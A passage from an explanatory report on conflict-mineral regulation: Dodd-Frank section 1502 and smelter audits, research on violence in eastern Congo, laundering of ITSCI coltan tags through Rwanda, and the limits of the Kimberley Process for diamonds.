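The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the due diligence guidance behind both the American and the European rules. It asks companies to set up a system for tracing their minerals, identify the risks, act on them, have smelters and refiners independently audited, and report every year. A company that finds a risk can sometimes keep buying while it tries to get the supplier to change, but the OECD recommends that it stop buying from a supplier that probably supports an armed group.

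The EU's regulation, which has applied since January 2021, covers companies that import ores and metals above set volumes, while the American rule covers companies that make finished products or hire others to make them. A European company that imports only finished phones has no duty under the EU regulation. The regulation covers minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, and national authorities can inspect an importer's records. Neither law requires a company to guarantee where its metal came from.

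### Why the audits concentrate on smelters

The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, has mapped about 2,800 mines in eastern Congo, and a single manufacturer may have around 1,000 suppliers. Nearly all the ore has to pass through a smelter or refinery, and the European Commission has put the number of these worldwide at about 500. Auditing each one once and sharing the results among all the buyers would take about 500 visits. If each of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 had instead inspected each of the 2,800 mines, they would have made about 2.8 million visits.

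The smelter is also the last good place to look for physical evidence of origin. Tin, tantalum and tungsten ores leave the mine with other rock attached, which can help identify where they came from. Smelting removes that rock and mixes ore from many sources.

The best-known audit scheme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, an industry programme. Auditors examine a smelter's buying policy, its purchase records and its checks on risky suppliers, and compare the amount of material it bought with the amount it processed and sold. The programme publishes a list of conforming smelters. Manufacturers ask their suppliers which smelters they use and check the answers against the list. GAO estimates that 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such a programme.

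About 42% of filers reported the number or percentage of smelters in their supply chains that had met the programme's standards. Combining these figures would not give a share for the whole industry, because many companies name the same smelters. Some companies probably also name smelters that never handled their metal, because suppliers often report on everything they sell instead of just the parts a particular customer bought.

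Even a manufacturer whose smelters have all passed an audit may not learn which countries its metal came from. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes tell buyers only that a smelter uses "high-risk" or "low-risk" countries. Others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Smelters also take part voluntarily, and some have withdrawn, arguing that many of their direct customers don't have to file with the SEC.

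The auditors get little scrutiny. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of the independent audits that companies file under the law. As of February 2023, the department had not done so.

### Could companies say where their metal came from?

GAO's figures for 2023 come from a random sample of 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Almost every company made the first inquiry. After it, 47% thought some of their metal might have come from Congo or its neighbours, 15% said none had, 1% said it was all scrap or recycled, and 33% could not tell.

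Further investigation mostly failed to establish where the minerals came from. About 94% of filers went on to conduct due diligence, and 62% of those, nearly 600 companies, could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Another 33% said the minerals may have come from there. None of them concluded that their minerals had come from elsewhere.

There is no clear sign of progress over time either. GAO (2016) found that 67% of the companies that did due diligence for their 2015 filings could not confirm the source. An earlier edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* reported that 53% could not determine it for 2022. The difference between 67% and 62% could be due to chance because the margins of error are so wide.

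Companies got somewhat better at saying whether armed groups had benefited from their minerals. In 2015, about 97% of the companies that investigated could not tell. By 2023, 15%, or roughly 140 companies, said they could, and all of those in GAO's sample reported that armed groups had not benefited. They may all have been right, since Congo supplies only a small part of the world's tin, tungsten and gold. But companies risked very little by remaining unsure, and would have had to publish any problem they found.

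About 42% of companies that sent questionnaires to their suppliers said that some suppliers had not replied, and 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. A supplier may also not know whose tin is in a part, because the part may go back and forth between two or three factories several times.

### The boycott

The law had its largest effect in Congo before anyone filed a report. Many companies decided that avoiding the region was easier than documenting a supply chain there. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Two electronics industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell and Nokia, then stopped buying from smelters that could not show their minerals were conflict-free.

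Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) report in *More legislation, more violence?* that the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had been buying up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped. When one buyer handles that much of a trade, this choke point can be used to close the trade as easily as to check it.

Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain some of the fall, but satellite images showed forest clearance slowing around mines for these metals and not around gold mines. Chinese buyers kept buying the minerals, but at a steep discount. *No Blood in my Mobile* (2025) also finds that the policy reduced exports from Congo and its neighbours.

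Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on artisanal mining, and Stoop and colleagues cite studies finding that the slump deprived mining communities of their livelihoods. They note that even the law's supporters acknowledged this harm but thought peace justified it. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one.

### Did violence fall?

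Most studies of the violence compare the territories that the law was most likely to affect with others in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010:

effect = change in the targeted territories − change in the other territories.

Suppose the chance of a battle in a given month rose from 13% to 20% in the targeted territories and from 8% to 10% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that changed violence everywhere by the same amount, such as a national election.

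Parker and Vadheim (2017) used this approach first, in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*. They explain their results with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit". An armed group that controls a tin mine for years has a reason to tax the miners lightly enough that they keep working. When the tin stops selling, the group loses that reason and may rob the miners or fight another group for a gold mine. Gold kept selling because it is easy to hide and melt, and because most of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule doesn't reach.

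Stoop and colleagues repeated the study with more than three times as many mines and three more years of data. Their figures for battles show how much depends on gold. In a targeted territory, every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a battle after the law. The average targeted territory had 46.8 gold mines, so

4.68 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

The chance had been 12.7% before the law, so this was an increase of about 44%.

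The economist Jeffrey Bloem worried that violence had spilled over into the comparison territories, which would make the law look less harmful than it was, so he compared Congo with other countries in sub-Saharan Africa instead. In a summary for the World Bank's development blog, he wrote that the law doubled the prevalence of conflict in Congo. His paper, *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, finds no evidence that the law reduced conflict across all the countries it covers.

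The longest study is by Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, who followed the territories until 2022.

| Study | Comparison | Years | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Targeted and other territories, 659 mines | 2004–2012 | Looting of civilians up at least 143%; more battles in gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | Targeted and other territories, 2,282 mines | 2004–2015 | With an average number of gold mines: battles up 44%, looting 51%, violence against civilians 28% |
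| Bloem | Congo and other African countries | 2004–2016 | Prevalence of conflict doubled |
| Rockmore and colleagues | Targeted and other territories, about 2,800 mines | 2004–2022 | With an average number of gold mines: violent events 69% more likely, battles 102% |

GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2024, finding no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo and linking the rule to a spread of violence around gold mines. But GAO used the same data as Rockmore and colleagues and much the same model, so their results shouldn't count as independent findings. All the studies in the table also draw on the same database of violent events. From 2017 that database relied increasingly on one new local source, which could make violence seem to rise. The result for gold held when Rockmore and colleagues left out the events that only this source had reported.

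The SEC objected that GAO had blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the law itself, and had wrongly inferred causes from its statistics. The first objection has some merit. GAO counts effects from July 2010, two years before the rule existed, reasoning that companies and governments acted in anticipation. Rockmore and colleagues find no jump in violence in 2014, when reporting began. The boycott probably caused most of the harm, and a law that introduced reporting without a boycott might have had different effects.

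The law's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events in the same places. Kabila's ban covered 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues treat as targeted. M23, an armed group that Rwanda allegedly supports, captured the capital of one targeted province in 2012 and returned in late 2021. Subtracting the trend elsewhere doesn't remove the effects of shocks like these. The evidence that the law failed to bring peace is strong, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

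### Where armed groups lost ground

Results were more encouraging at mines for tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3Ts"). The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes resulting from the SEC's rule had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around these mines. UN investigators also found that the groups had fewer opportunities to profit as the schemes spread. A 2020 report found that households in areas with such schemes experienced less interference from undisciplined soldiers. Some of the improvement came from companies replacing hand digging with heavily guarded industrial mines.

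The statistics are less clear. Baik and colleagues (2024) found that violence fell in 3T territories after 2014 and rose in gold territories. Rockmore and colleagues object that the data start in 2010, so the period before 2014 already includes the boycott. The fall in violence could therefore be a recovery from the boycott.

Their main results show no measurable effect in 3T territories. In one alternative version, the estimates in their table indicate less violence in the territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, but they describe an increase in the text. Stoop and colleagues found that looting fell slightly as the number of 3T mines rose, but the result was only weakly significant. A modest improvement around these mines seems possible.

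The Becker Friedman Institute's *Nothing Gold Can Stay* reports that the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of Congolese gold mines fell by 9.4% over the six years after inspectors certified them as conflict-free. This figure alone doesn't show that violence fell overall, because armed groups may have moved to uncertified mines.

These gains are also fragile. A 2023 survey by the International Peace Information Service found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of artisanal 3T sites and 55% of gold sites. In December 2023, UN investigators reported that due diligence for the 3Ts had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered with mining. Smugglers have obtained official tags for ore from unapproved mines.

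Outside Congo, checking where minerals come from has become more common. Companies write sourcing conditions into their contracts, and at least one has dropped every smelter that did not meet the audit programme's standards. In 2023, 42 companies also reported on cobalt, which the law doesn't cover. One organisation that helps trace minerals in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. In one, an armed group reportedly burned down a mining policeman's house and kidnapped his wife and children. A manufacturer on another continent would probably not have heard of this without a tracing scheme.

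### Disclosure, origin and peace

A company can comply fully with section 1502 without knowing where its tin came from. If it questions its suppliers, looks up their smelters and reports that the origin remains unclear, it has accurately told the public what it knows. As a disclosure requirement, the law has worked fairly well, since about 1,000 companies a year still publish what they know.

Establishing a mineral's origin would take reliable evidence from the mine and from everyone who handled the ore afterwards, most of whom never file with the SEC.

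Knowing exactly where every mineral came from might still not have done much to bring peace. UN investigators found that M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month at a single border crossing by taxing people who carried goods out of Congo on foot. Other groups that lost income from mines turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil. Experts told GAO that disputes over land, ethnic tensions and interference by neighbouring countries would have kept the war going even without any income from minerals.

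## How did smuggled ore get official tags?

Officials and exporters in Central Africa have supplied smugglers with genuine tags, which make ore from unapproved mines look properly documented all the way to the smelter. Most of these tags come from the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which the tin industry's trade association set up in 2009 and the tantalum industry's association later joined. ITSCI works in Congo, Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda. Pact, an American non-profit, distributes the tags and monitors the supply chains, but government agents attach the tags to the sacks.

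### One sack of coltan

Suppose a digger in eastern Congo fills a 50-kilogram sack with coltan, the ore of tantalum. Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), from an organisation that investigates the trade in natural resources, describes what should happen to the sack:

| Step | What goes on record | Whose honesty it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the mine and find no armed groups, child miners or pregnant women at work | A "green" rating | The inspectors |
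| A government agent seals the sack at the mine | The tag's number, the weight and the name of the mine | The agent |
| A trader opens the sack at a depot to clean the ore, and a mining official reseals it | A second tag | The trader, who could add other ore, and the official |
| The exporter ships the ore | A government certificate that the mine and the chain of custody met regional standards | The exporter and the officials who issue the certificate |

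The agent at the mine matters most, because everyone after him relies on what he recorded. If he puts an approved mine's tag on a sack from a militia-controlled mine, the later paperwork will match the false entry. Agents are usually badly paid, and Global Witness found that they try to tag as much ore as possible, whatever its origin, partly because they would rather see Congo export it than lose it to smugglers supplying Rwanda.

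Since November 2021, Congolese exporters have also been able to assess unapproved mines themselves. A mine can then sell ore for up to three years before an inspector has to visit. This helps honest miners who would otherwise wait years for an inspection, but it lets a company that wants the ore decide whether the mine is acceptable.

A checker can avoid relying on the agent's word by comparing the weight of ore tagged for a mine with the amount the mine could have produced.

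### More ore than the mines produced

Global Witness made this comparison for Nzibira, a trading town in the Congolese province of South Kivu. It covered the seven mines there that officials treated as green, from January to March 2021:

| Mine | Ore tagged (tonnes) | Estimated output (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chembeke | 22.8 | 0.3 |
| Zola-Zola D23 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Mushangi D8 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Four others | 32.7 | 7.2 |
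| Total | 82.9 | 16.1 |

The share that must have come from somewhere else is

(82.9 − 16.1) ÷ 82.9 ≈ 81%.

The output figures are estimates from government and industry officials, not weights taken at the mines. But actual output would have to be about five times the estimates to explain the gap, and Global Witness photographs from that year show Chembeke abandoned. At nearby Lubuhu, officials tagged about 15 times as much tin ore as the two approved mines produced. One trader said he had declared ore as coming from a mine that everyone knew had been inactive for a year.

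Some of Nzibira's extra ore came from Lukoma, a mine that a militia occupied until May 2021. The militia charged traders about $5 for each 50-kilogram parcel and gave them receipts. According to one person Global Witness interviewed, the officials who applied the tags often saw these receipts and tagged the sacks anyway. Global Witness acknowledges that not all ore from unapproved mines funds armed groups, but buyers can't use the tags to identify the ore that does, because officials tag both kinds.

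ITSCI (2022) replied that the investigation contained "contradictions, inaccuracies and selective reporting". ITSCI had already said that no system could prevent all fraud, according to Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*. It argued that around 18 other mines in the area could account for the difference at Nzibira. Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) objects that ITSCI did not name those mines.

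Eighteen mines could have produced the missing 67 tonnes if each yielded about 1.2 tonnes a month, which is more than the average for the seven approved mines but not impossible. But the official figures, which come from ITSCI's logbooks, attribute all 83 tonnes to the seven approved mines. If most of the ore came from 18 others, the logbooks had the wrong mine for most of it.

### Who paid, and what went unreported

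ITSCI gets about 80% of its money from companies at the mining end of the supply chain and only 1% from those at the other end, such as electronics makers, according to IMPACT, a non-profit that has run its own tracing projects in Congo. ITSCI hopes to raise that 1% share to 10%. Much of its funding comes from a levy on exporters of tagged ore, who can pass the cost down to the diggers by paying less for the ore.

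ITSCI collects a levy on tagged ore, which gives it a reason to tag more. If the rate per tonne was the same for all of Nzibira's ore, Global Witness's estimate implies that about four-fifths of the levy income from those seven mines' tags in early 2021 came from ore that should not have had them. The tin association that ran ITSCI also represented some of the largest buyers of the ore. ITSCI denies that this was a conflict of interest.

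Global Witness gives two examples of how these interests may have affected what ITSCI told its members and the public. After a local organisation reported false tagging around Nzibira in 2015, Pact hired a consultant to investigate. He concluded that tagged ore was coming from areas under militia control, and that officials and ITSCI's local agents knew this and were covering it up. In its public incident reports, ITSCI acknowledged claims of laundering but left out the militias and the role of its agents. In the second example, SMB, a company with a large coltan concession at Rubaya in North Kivu, moved to a rival tagging scheme in December 2018. The tin association then allegedly sent its members warnings about the company, and buyers' doubts left 120 tonnes of its ore stuck.

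ITSCI denies playing down incidents or using them against a competitor. The consultant's findings are the stronger evidence, because ITSCI's own partner had hired the consultant. They show that ITSCI withheld important information, but they don't show that it did so for money.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative, the industry body that runs the best-known smelter audits, used to recognise ITSCI as a source of assurance about mines. IMPACT says that ITSCI lost this recognition after three years of talks about gaps in its system. ITSCI (2026) says instead that it chose to pause the recognition process in December 2023, because outside recognition encouraged companies to rely on the scheme rather than do their own checks. It adds that the initiative is now ending recognition for all such schemes.

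### Coltan from Rubaya

Rubaya's mines supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. The armed group M23, with support from Rwandan troops, captured them on 30 April 2024. Eight days later ITSCI suspended tagging in the whole territory. The ore could no longer get a tag there, so it went to Rwanda.

The *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2024), by the UN panel that monitors sanctions on Congo, describes how M23 ran the trade. M23 set up a "ministry" for minerals, sold permits to diggers and traders, and arrested people who sold to anyone else. Witnesses saw convoys of four or five vehicles leave Rubaya twice a week, each vehicle able to carry up to five tonnes. Full vehicles would have moved at least 170 tonnes a month, but the experts estimated about 120 tonnes of coltan, and the head of the UN mission in Congo conservatively estimated 100.

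M23 taxed coltan at $7 per kilogram, so its monthly income from this tax was roughly

120,000 kg × $7 = $840,000.

The experts rounded this down to "at least $800,000". Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) says traders pay $4 of the $7 to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government. If that split already applied in 2024, M23's share was closer to $480,000 a month.

Traders in Rwanda mixed the ore with local production. The UN experts said at least 150 tonnes had entered Rwandan exports this way by late 2024, and called it the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains on record. The 150 tonnes is a cautious minimum, since 120 tonnes a month for six months would come to 720. Global Witness estimates that smugglers took at least 1,400 tonnes to Rwanda in the first year of M23's control.

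A later UN report found that Rwanda had exaggerated its mining output to hide the smuggling, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. Rwanda claimed to mine 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore a year, but data from its own statistics institute contradicted this. The Rwandan government replied that its mining sector is regulated, unlike eastern Congo's. *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* adds that the UN experts named the Rwandan exporter Boss Mining Solution as a buyer.

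M23 has since taken Nzibira too. By late 2025, it controlled nearly half of South Kivu's tin ore and coltan production, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025).

### How Congolese ore became Rwandan

Four traders told Global Witness that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya received ITSCI tags in Rwanda. One said the exporter's staff tagged the sacks in Kigali, the capital, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A third collected his at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border.

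Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought ore from Rubaya. For one exporter, Kanzamin, it cited four traders and an employee, who said the company had opened a small laboratory in Rubaya to test the ore.

ITSCI objects that Global Witness did not link any particular shipment to an armed group. That is a fair criticism of any attempt to say how much smuggled ore each company sold, but it is less persuasive against the general finding, because several witnesses were describing their own smuggling and the UN experts had reached similar conclusions. ITSCI also says that agents in Rwanda receive a limited number of tags every two weeks, based on what each mine could plausibly produce. But in 2025 ITSCI recorded 184 incidents involving implausible amounts of ore or misuse of tags,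 and classed 44 of them as high-risk.

ITSCI's best defence is that much of Rwanda's ore no longer carries its tags. Its figures for tantalum ore, combined with those in a ITSCI statement on trade data, show the change:

| | 2024 (tonnes) | 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Exports from Rwanda that ITSCI recorded | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Other countries' imports from Rwanda | 2,909 | 3,264 |
| Difference | 555 | 1,226 |

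The increase in 2025 therefore happened outside ITSCI, but the 2024 figures look worse for the scheme. M23 took Rubaya that year, and Global Witness calculates that ITSCI-tagged coltan exports grew almost exactly as much as Rwanda's official coltan exports and made up nearly all of them. Smugglers may have used ITSCI's tags first and then moved to other schemes or avoided tags altogether.

Some exporters moved from ITSCI to Better Mining, a smaller rival. ITSCI suspended Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and the company started working with Better Mining the same month. After ITSCI suspended Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025, a new company with the same address began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers, also through Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging any conflict ore. It does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so outsiders know less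 about its failures than about ITSCI's.

Since May 2026, a separate non-profit has run ITSCI in place of the tin association. This deals with one of the criticisms from 2022, but it won't change ITSCI's incentives much if exporters' levies still pay for most of its work.

### Apple and the Congo–Rwanda agreement

In December 2024, Congo's lawyers also filed criminal complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium, accusing them of using laundered conflict minerals. Apple strongly disputed this and said it had told its suppliers earlier that year to stop buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda, because the fighting made proper checks impossible. French prosecutors dropped their case in early 2025, and neither complaint seems to have led to a trial.

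Ecofin Agency's *DRC/Rwanda* (2026) says that Global Witness's latest findings support Congo's accusations. But the findings give stronger support to the claim that conflict coltan reaches big brands than to a case against Apple. The smelter that Global Witness connects to Apple is Ulba, in Kazakhstan. Apple listed Ulba as a supplier for 2023, the year before M23 captured Rubaya. Ulba denies that the coltan it bought was linked to the conflict.

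Outsiders can't easily tell whether Apple's instruction to its suppliers worked, because Apple stopped naming smelters in its 2024 filing with American regulators. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* (2026) reports that Apple did not answer when Global Witness asked why. A supplier could also break the rule without knowing it, because smelters mix ore from different sources.

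In a peace agreement signed in Washington in June 2025, Congo and Rwanda promised to cooperate on responsible mineral trade. Their negotiators initialled a more detailed economic framework that November, but it takes effect only if both sides carry out their security commitments. Just Security's *Getting Critical Minerals Certification and Due Diligence Right In the DRC-Rwanda Accord* criticises the framework for referring to "export certification" and "due diligence" without saying how either would work. The framework therefore doesn't settle who would attach or check the tags. In 2026 the UN Security Council extended its sanctions on Congo's armed groups until July 2027 and asked its experts for their next report by 30 December 2026.

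### Testing the ore itself

Buyers could rely less on tags if they tested the ore. Germany's geological survey developed the analytical fingerprint, a test for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores. A laboratory identifies the minerals in a sample with an electron microscope, then vaporises tiny spots on individual grains with a laser and measures their trace elements. Ore from different deposits contains different mixtures of minerals and trace elements because the rocks formed at different times and from different fluids. Like the search for Blackwell traces in a model's weights, the test works by comparison, in this case with a library of samples from known mines.

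The test is better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. If ore tagged as coming from a certain Rwandan mine looks nothing like the samples from there, the tag is probably false. If the ore does match, it could still come from a similar deposit nearby that the library doesn't include. The library also needs new samples as miners reach different parts of a deposit, and collecting them requires access to the mine. M23 controls that access at Rubaya. If a sack contains ore from two mines, a sample from it may not match either one well.

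Global Witness says the method is broadly accepted as highly effective and precise, while Rwanda has questioned its reliability. Even a good test would produce some false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 90% of falsely tagged sacks and 5% of correctly tagged ones. If 100 of 1,000 sacks are falsely tagged, it flags 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the flagged sacks are correctly tagged.

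Inspectors could reduce this problem by testing many sacks from the same exporter. With 20 honest sacks and a 5% error rate, they would expect one false alarm, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3% if the errors are independent. But if the library has no samples from the part of the mine where the exporter bought its ore, the test could wrongly flag all 20.

Laboratory preparation and analysis take too long for an agent sealing sacks at a mine, so the method suits spot checks on exporters or smelters, and even those need governments to agree. Germany spent millions of dollars developing the test, but an expert involved told Global Witness that Rwanda had repeatedly refused to use it. As a result, Global Witness says, nobody has applied it for its intended purpose. However, two trading companies, SOGECOM and Halcyon, cite "geo-fingerprinting" as evidence that they did not buy conflict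 coltan from Rubaya. A test that a seller arranges is weak evidence unless someone independent chose the samples.

A laboratory usually measures coltan's tantalum content before export, and this much simpler test gives a clue to the ore's origin. Global Witness saw a result of more than 41% for one sample tested in Rwanda, where coltan typically contains far less. That was a good reason to ask which mine the ore came from before anyone shipped it, though it doesn't prove the ore was Congolese. The laboratory, Alex Stewart International, said it could not comment.

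## What did the Kimberley Process stop, and what did it let through?

The Kimberley Process gave governments a lawful way to shut rebel groups out of the diamond market, and rebels now seem to sell a much smaller share of the world's diamonds than they did in the 1990s. It has done little about diamonds that fund violence by governments, and its certificates often don't show where a stone came from. Governments issue these certificates under national law, which makes them harder for traders to ignore than a voluntary tagging scheme but doesn't make them more accurate.

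### How the scheme works

Southern African diamond producers began the Kimberley Process talks in 2000, when rebels in Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia were paying for their wars with rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. The talks led to a certification scheme that began in 2003.

Suppose a company in Botswana sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a dealer in Antwerp. Officials in Botswana check the seller's papers, seal the parcel and issue a certificate. When the parcel arrives, Belgian officials compare it with the certificate, and they must refuse any parcel without one. Members of the Kimberley Process may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a suspended country loses nearly all its lawful buyers.

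Members also review one another's controls and publish statistics on production and trade. RIA Novosti's *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026), for example, used them to report that the EU's exports of rough diamonds fell by 26%, or more than $1 billion, in 2025. The figures can also expose false papers. Leaving aside old stocks, a country can't honestly export more than

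production + imports.

If a country exports more diamonds than it mines and imports, it must be getting stones from somewhere it hasn't declared. In 2004 members of the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because it could not explain where its exports came from.

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". Changing this definition requires consensus, so any one of the scheme's 60 participants can block a change. Those participants represent 86 countries, because the EU's 27 members act as one. Industry and civil society groups attend as observers and have no say in the final decision.

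### What the 99.8% figure measures

Ahmed bin Sulayem writes in *Indispensable integrity* that conflict diamonds made up an estimated 4–15% of the world market before the Kimberley Process and have consistently made up less than 1% since. He is one of the scheme's most prominent defenders and has chaired it. Arab News' *World diamond industry faces shakeup as NGO quits* identifies him as executive chairman of the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, where the Emirates' diamond trade is based, so he has an interest in the certificates' reputation.

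The usual example is Sierra Leone, whose legal diamond exports grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to more than $100 million a year by the mid-2000s. But the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola ended in 2002, before the first certificates were issued. Once the governments had the mines back, much of the output would have gone through official channels anyway. The certificates probably helped keep it there, though nobody can tell from the fall in conflict diamonds how much was due to them and how much to peace.

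Supporters also often quote a figure of 99.8%. Good Governance Africa repeats the scheme's claim that its members have stemmed that share of the world's conflict-diamond production. But an older news report, archived by Global Policy Forum, gives about 99.8% as the members' share of all rough diamonds mined. Under that definition, the figure measures membership, and it includes diamonds that militias dig up in member countries as well as those from well-run industrial mines.

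The membership figure helps explain why so many countries joined, because a trading centre that stayed out could lawfully buy from the producers of only 0.2% of the world's rough diamonds. The figure does not support claims such as the one South Africa's mining minister, Susan Shabangu, made in 2013 that 99% of traded diamonds were conflict-free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*, 2013).

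Bin Sulayem's "less than 1%" figure for conflict diamonds depends on how the term is defined. Russia is the world's largest diamond producer, and the share would be many times higher if Kimberley Process members counted stones that help to pay for its war in Ukraine.

### The embargo on the Central African Republic

Kimberley Process members have officially recognised only two cases of conflict diamonds since 2003, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, by the International Peace Information Service with IMPACT and other civil society groups. The cases were Côte d'Ivoire in the mid-to-late 2000s and the Central African Republic, which members suspended in 2013 after a rebel coalition seized the capital.

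The suspension cut off lawful exports but not the trade. IPIS and its co-authors write that members stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries, while hundreds of thousands of carats reached the world market. A carat is 0.2 grams, so even 100,000 carats weigh only

100,000 × 0.2 g = 20 kg.

One traveller could carry that in a suitcase. A smuggler who took the stones across the border and passed them off as local production would get a genuine certificate for them, much as traders got Rwandan tags for Congolese coltan.

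Fighting also kept monitors away from the mines. Producers therefore sent photographs of their output, which the scheme's experts hoped to compare with the sizes, shapes and colours typical of the area. The photographs showed the stones in piles, with date stamps printed over them, so nobody could assess the stones properly. Experts at a 2018 meeting in Antwerp said the biggest technical problem was the internet connection for uploading the photographs.

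Members lifted the embargo in 2024. Bin Sulayem says they did so on the condition that the country followed a verifiable plan, and he argues that monitored legal trade is better than smuggling. His argument is reasonable because an embargo that stops so few shipments mostly hurts honest sellers. But IPIS and its co-authors report that conflict-free certificates now cover diamonds traded by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. Wagner fought on the government's side, so its diamonds don't meet the definition of conflict diamonds.

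### Marange

The same limit in the definition mattered more in Zimbabwe, where diamonds from the Marange fields did not count as conflict diamonds because no rebel group was involved. *Global Witness leaves ‘diamond laundering’ Kimberley Process, calls Zimbabwe decision an outrage* reports that the army seized the fields in 2008, killing hundreds of people and driving thousands of miners off their claims. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* adds that government forces fired on miners from helicopters.

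Members could still press Zimbabwe over its controls, and it committed to ending the violence, smuggling and illegal military involvement at Marange. Gooch (2011), a founding director of Global Witness, wrote in June 2011 that the scheme had repeatedly failed over three years to hold Zimbabwe to those commitments. Human Rights Watch reported further abuses in August. Global Witness recorded that members approved exports from Marange anyway in November, at a meeting in Kinshasa that the scheme's civil society coalition boycotted.

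Global Witness, which had helped found the Kimberley Process, left it in December 2011. In a statement quoted by Fin24, Gooch said that the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela, and violence in Zimbabwe. She also called it "an accomplice to diamond laundering". Eli Izhakoff, the president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. He had a point, since observers can raise problems with officials, but they had objected to the Marange exports for months and had no vote to stop them.

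### How a parcel loses its origin

Dealers sort rough diamonds by size, colour and quality, because each buyer wants a particular kind. This mixes stones from many mines. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 similar stones, 600 from Botswana, 300 from Angola and 100 from Russia, and divides them into parcels of ten without regard to origin. The chance that a given parcel contains at least one Russian stone is about

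1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

To export the parcel, the dealer gets a new certificate that describes the contents as of mixed origin. IPIS and its co-authors point out that trading centres can issue as many of these certificates as they like and don't have to list the countries of origin. Even with a list, the buyer couldn't tell which country each stone came from.

New certificates of this kind make up a large share of the total. In the late 2010s, Antwerp's Diamond Office printed about 30,000 of the 60,000 certificates that the scheme's members issued each year. Belgium has no diamond mines, so about half of those certificates covered stones that had already crossed at least one border.

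Officials don't claim that the certificate proves origin. In 2018 the chair of the scheme's Working Group of Diamond Experts told visitors at the Diamond Office that it was "a conflict-free certificate" and complained that non-profits often mistook it for a certificate of origin.

A diamond's appearance doesn't show whether a rebel group sold it. An official certifying it has to know where it was mined and who controlled the mine, or else trust the previous certificate. If an exporter in a neighbouring country passed off a Central African diamond as local, every later certificate would repeat the mistake.

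IMPACT left the scheme over this problem in December 2017. Its director, Joanne Lebert, told members that governments' internal controls did not provide evidence of traceability and that consumers had "a false confidence about where their diamonds come from", according to IMPACT's *Non-Profit Announces Departure from Conflict Diamonds Certification Scheme*. In response, Bin Sulayem told Arab News that the organisation had held too much power among the civil society groups, a claim that did not address her criticism of the controls.

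The certificates no longer apply once a stone is cut. The industry then relies on the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, under which sellers include a statement about a diamond's origin on each invoice. According to IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect*, the council widened this voluntary system in September 2026 to cover human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. Bin Sulayem says that companies that break the rules face expulsion from diamond exchanges and legal action. Before the change, IMPACT said that companies assessed themselves and typically relied on Kimberley certificates as proof of origin. A warranty based only on a certificate can't be more reliable than that certificate.

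### The attempt to trace Russian stones

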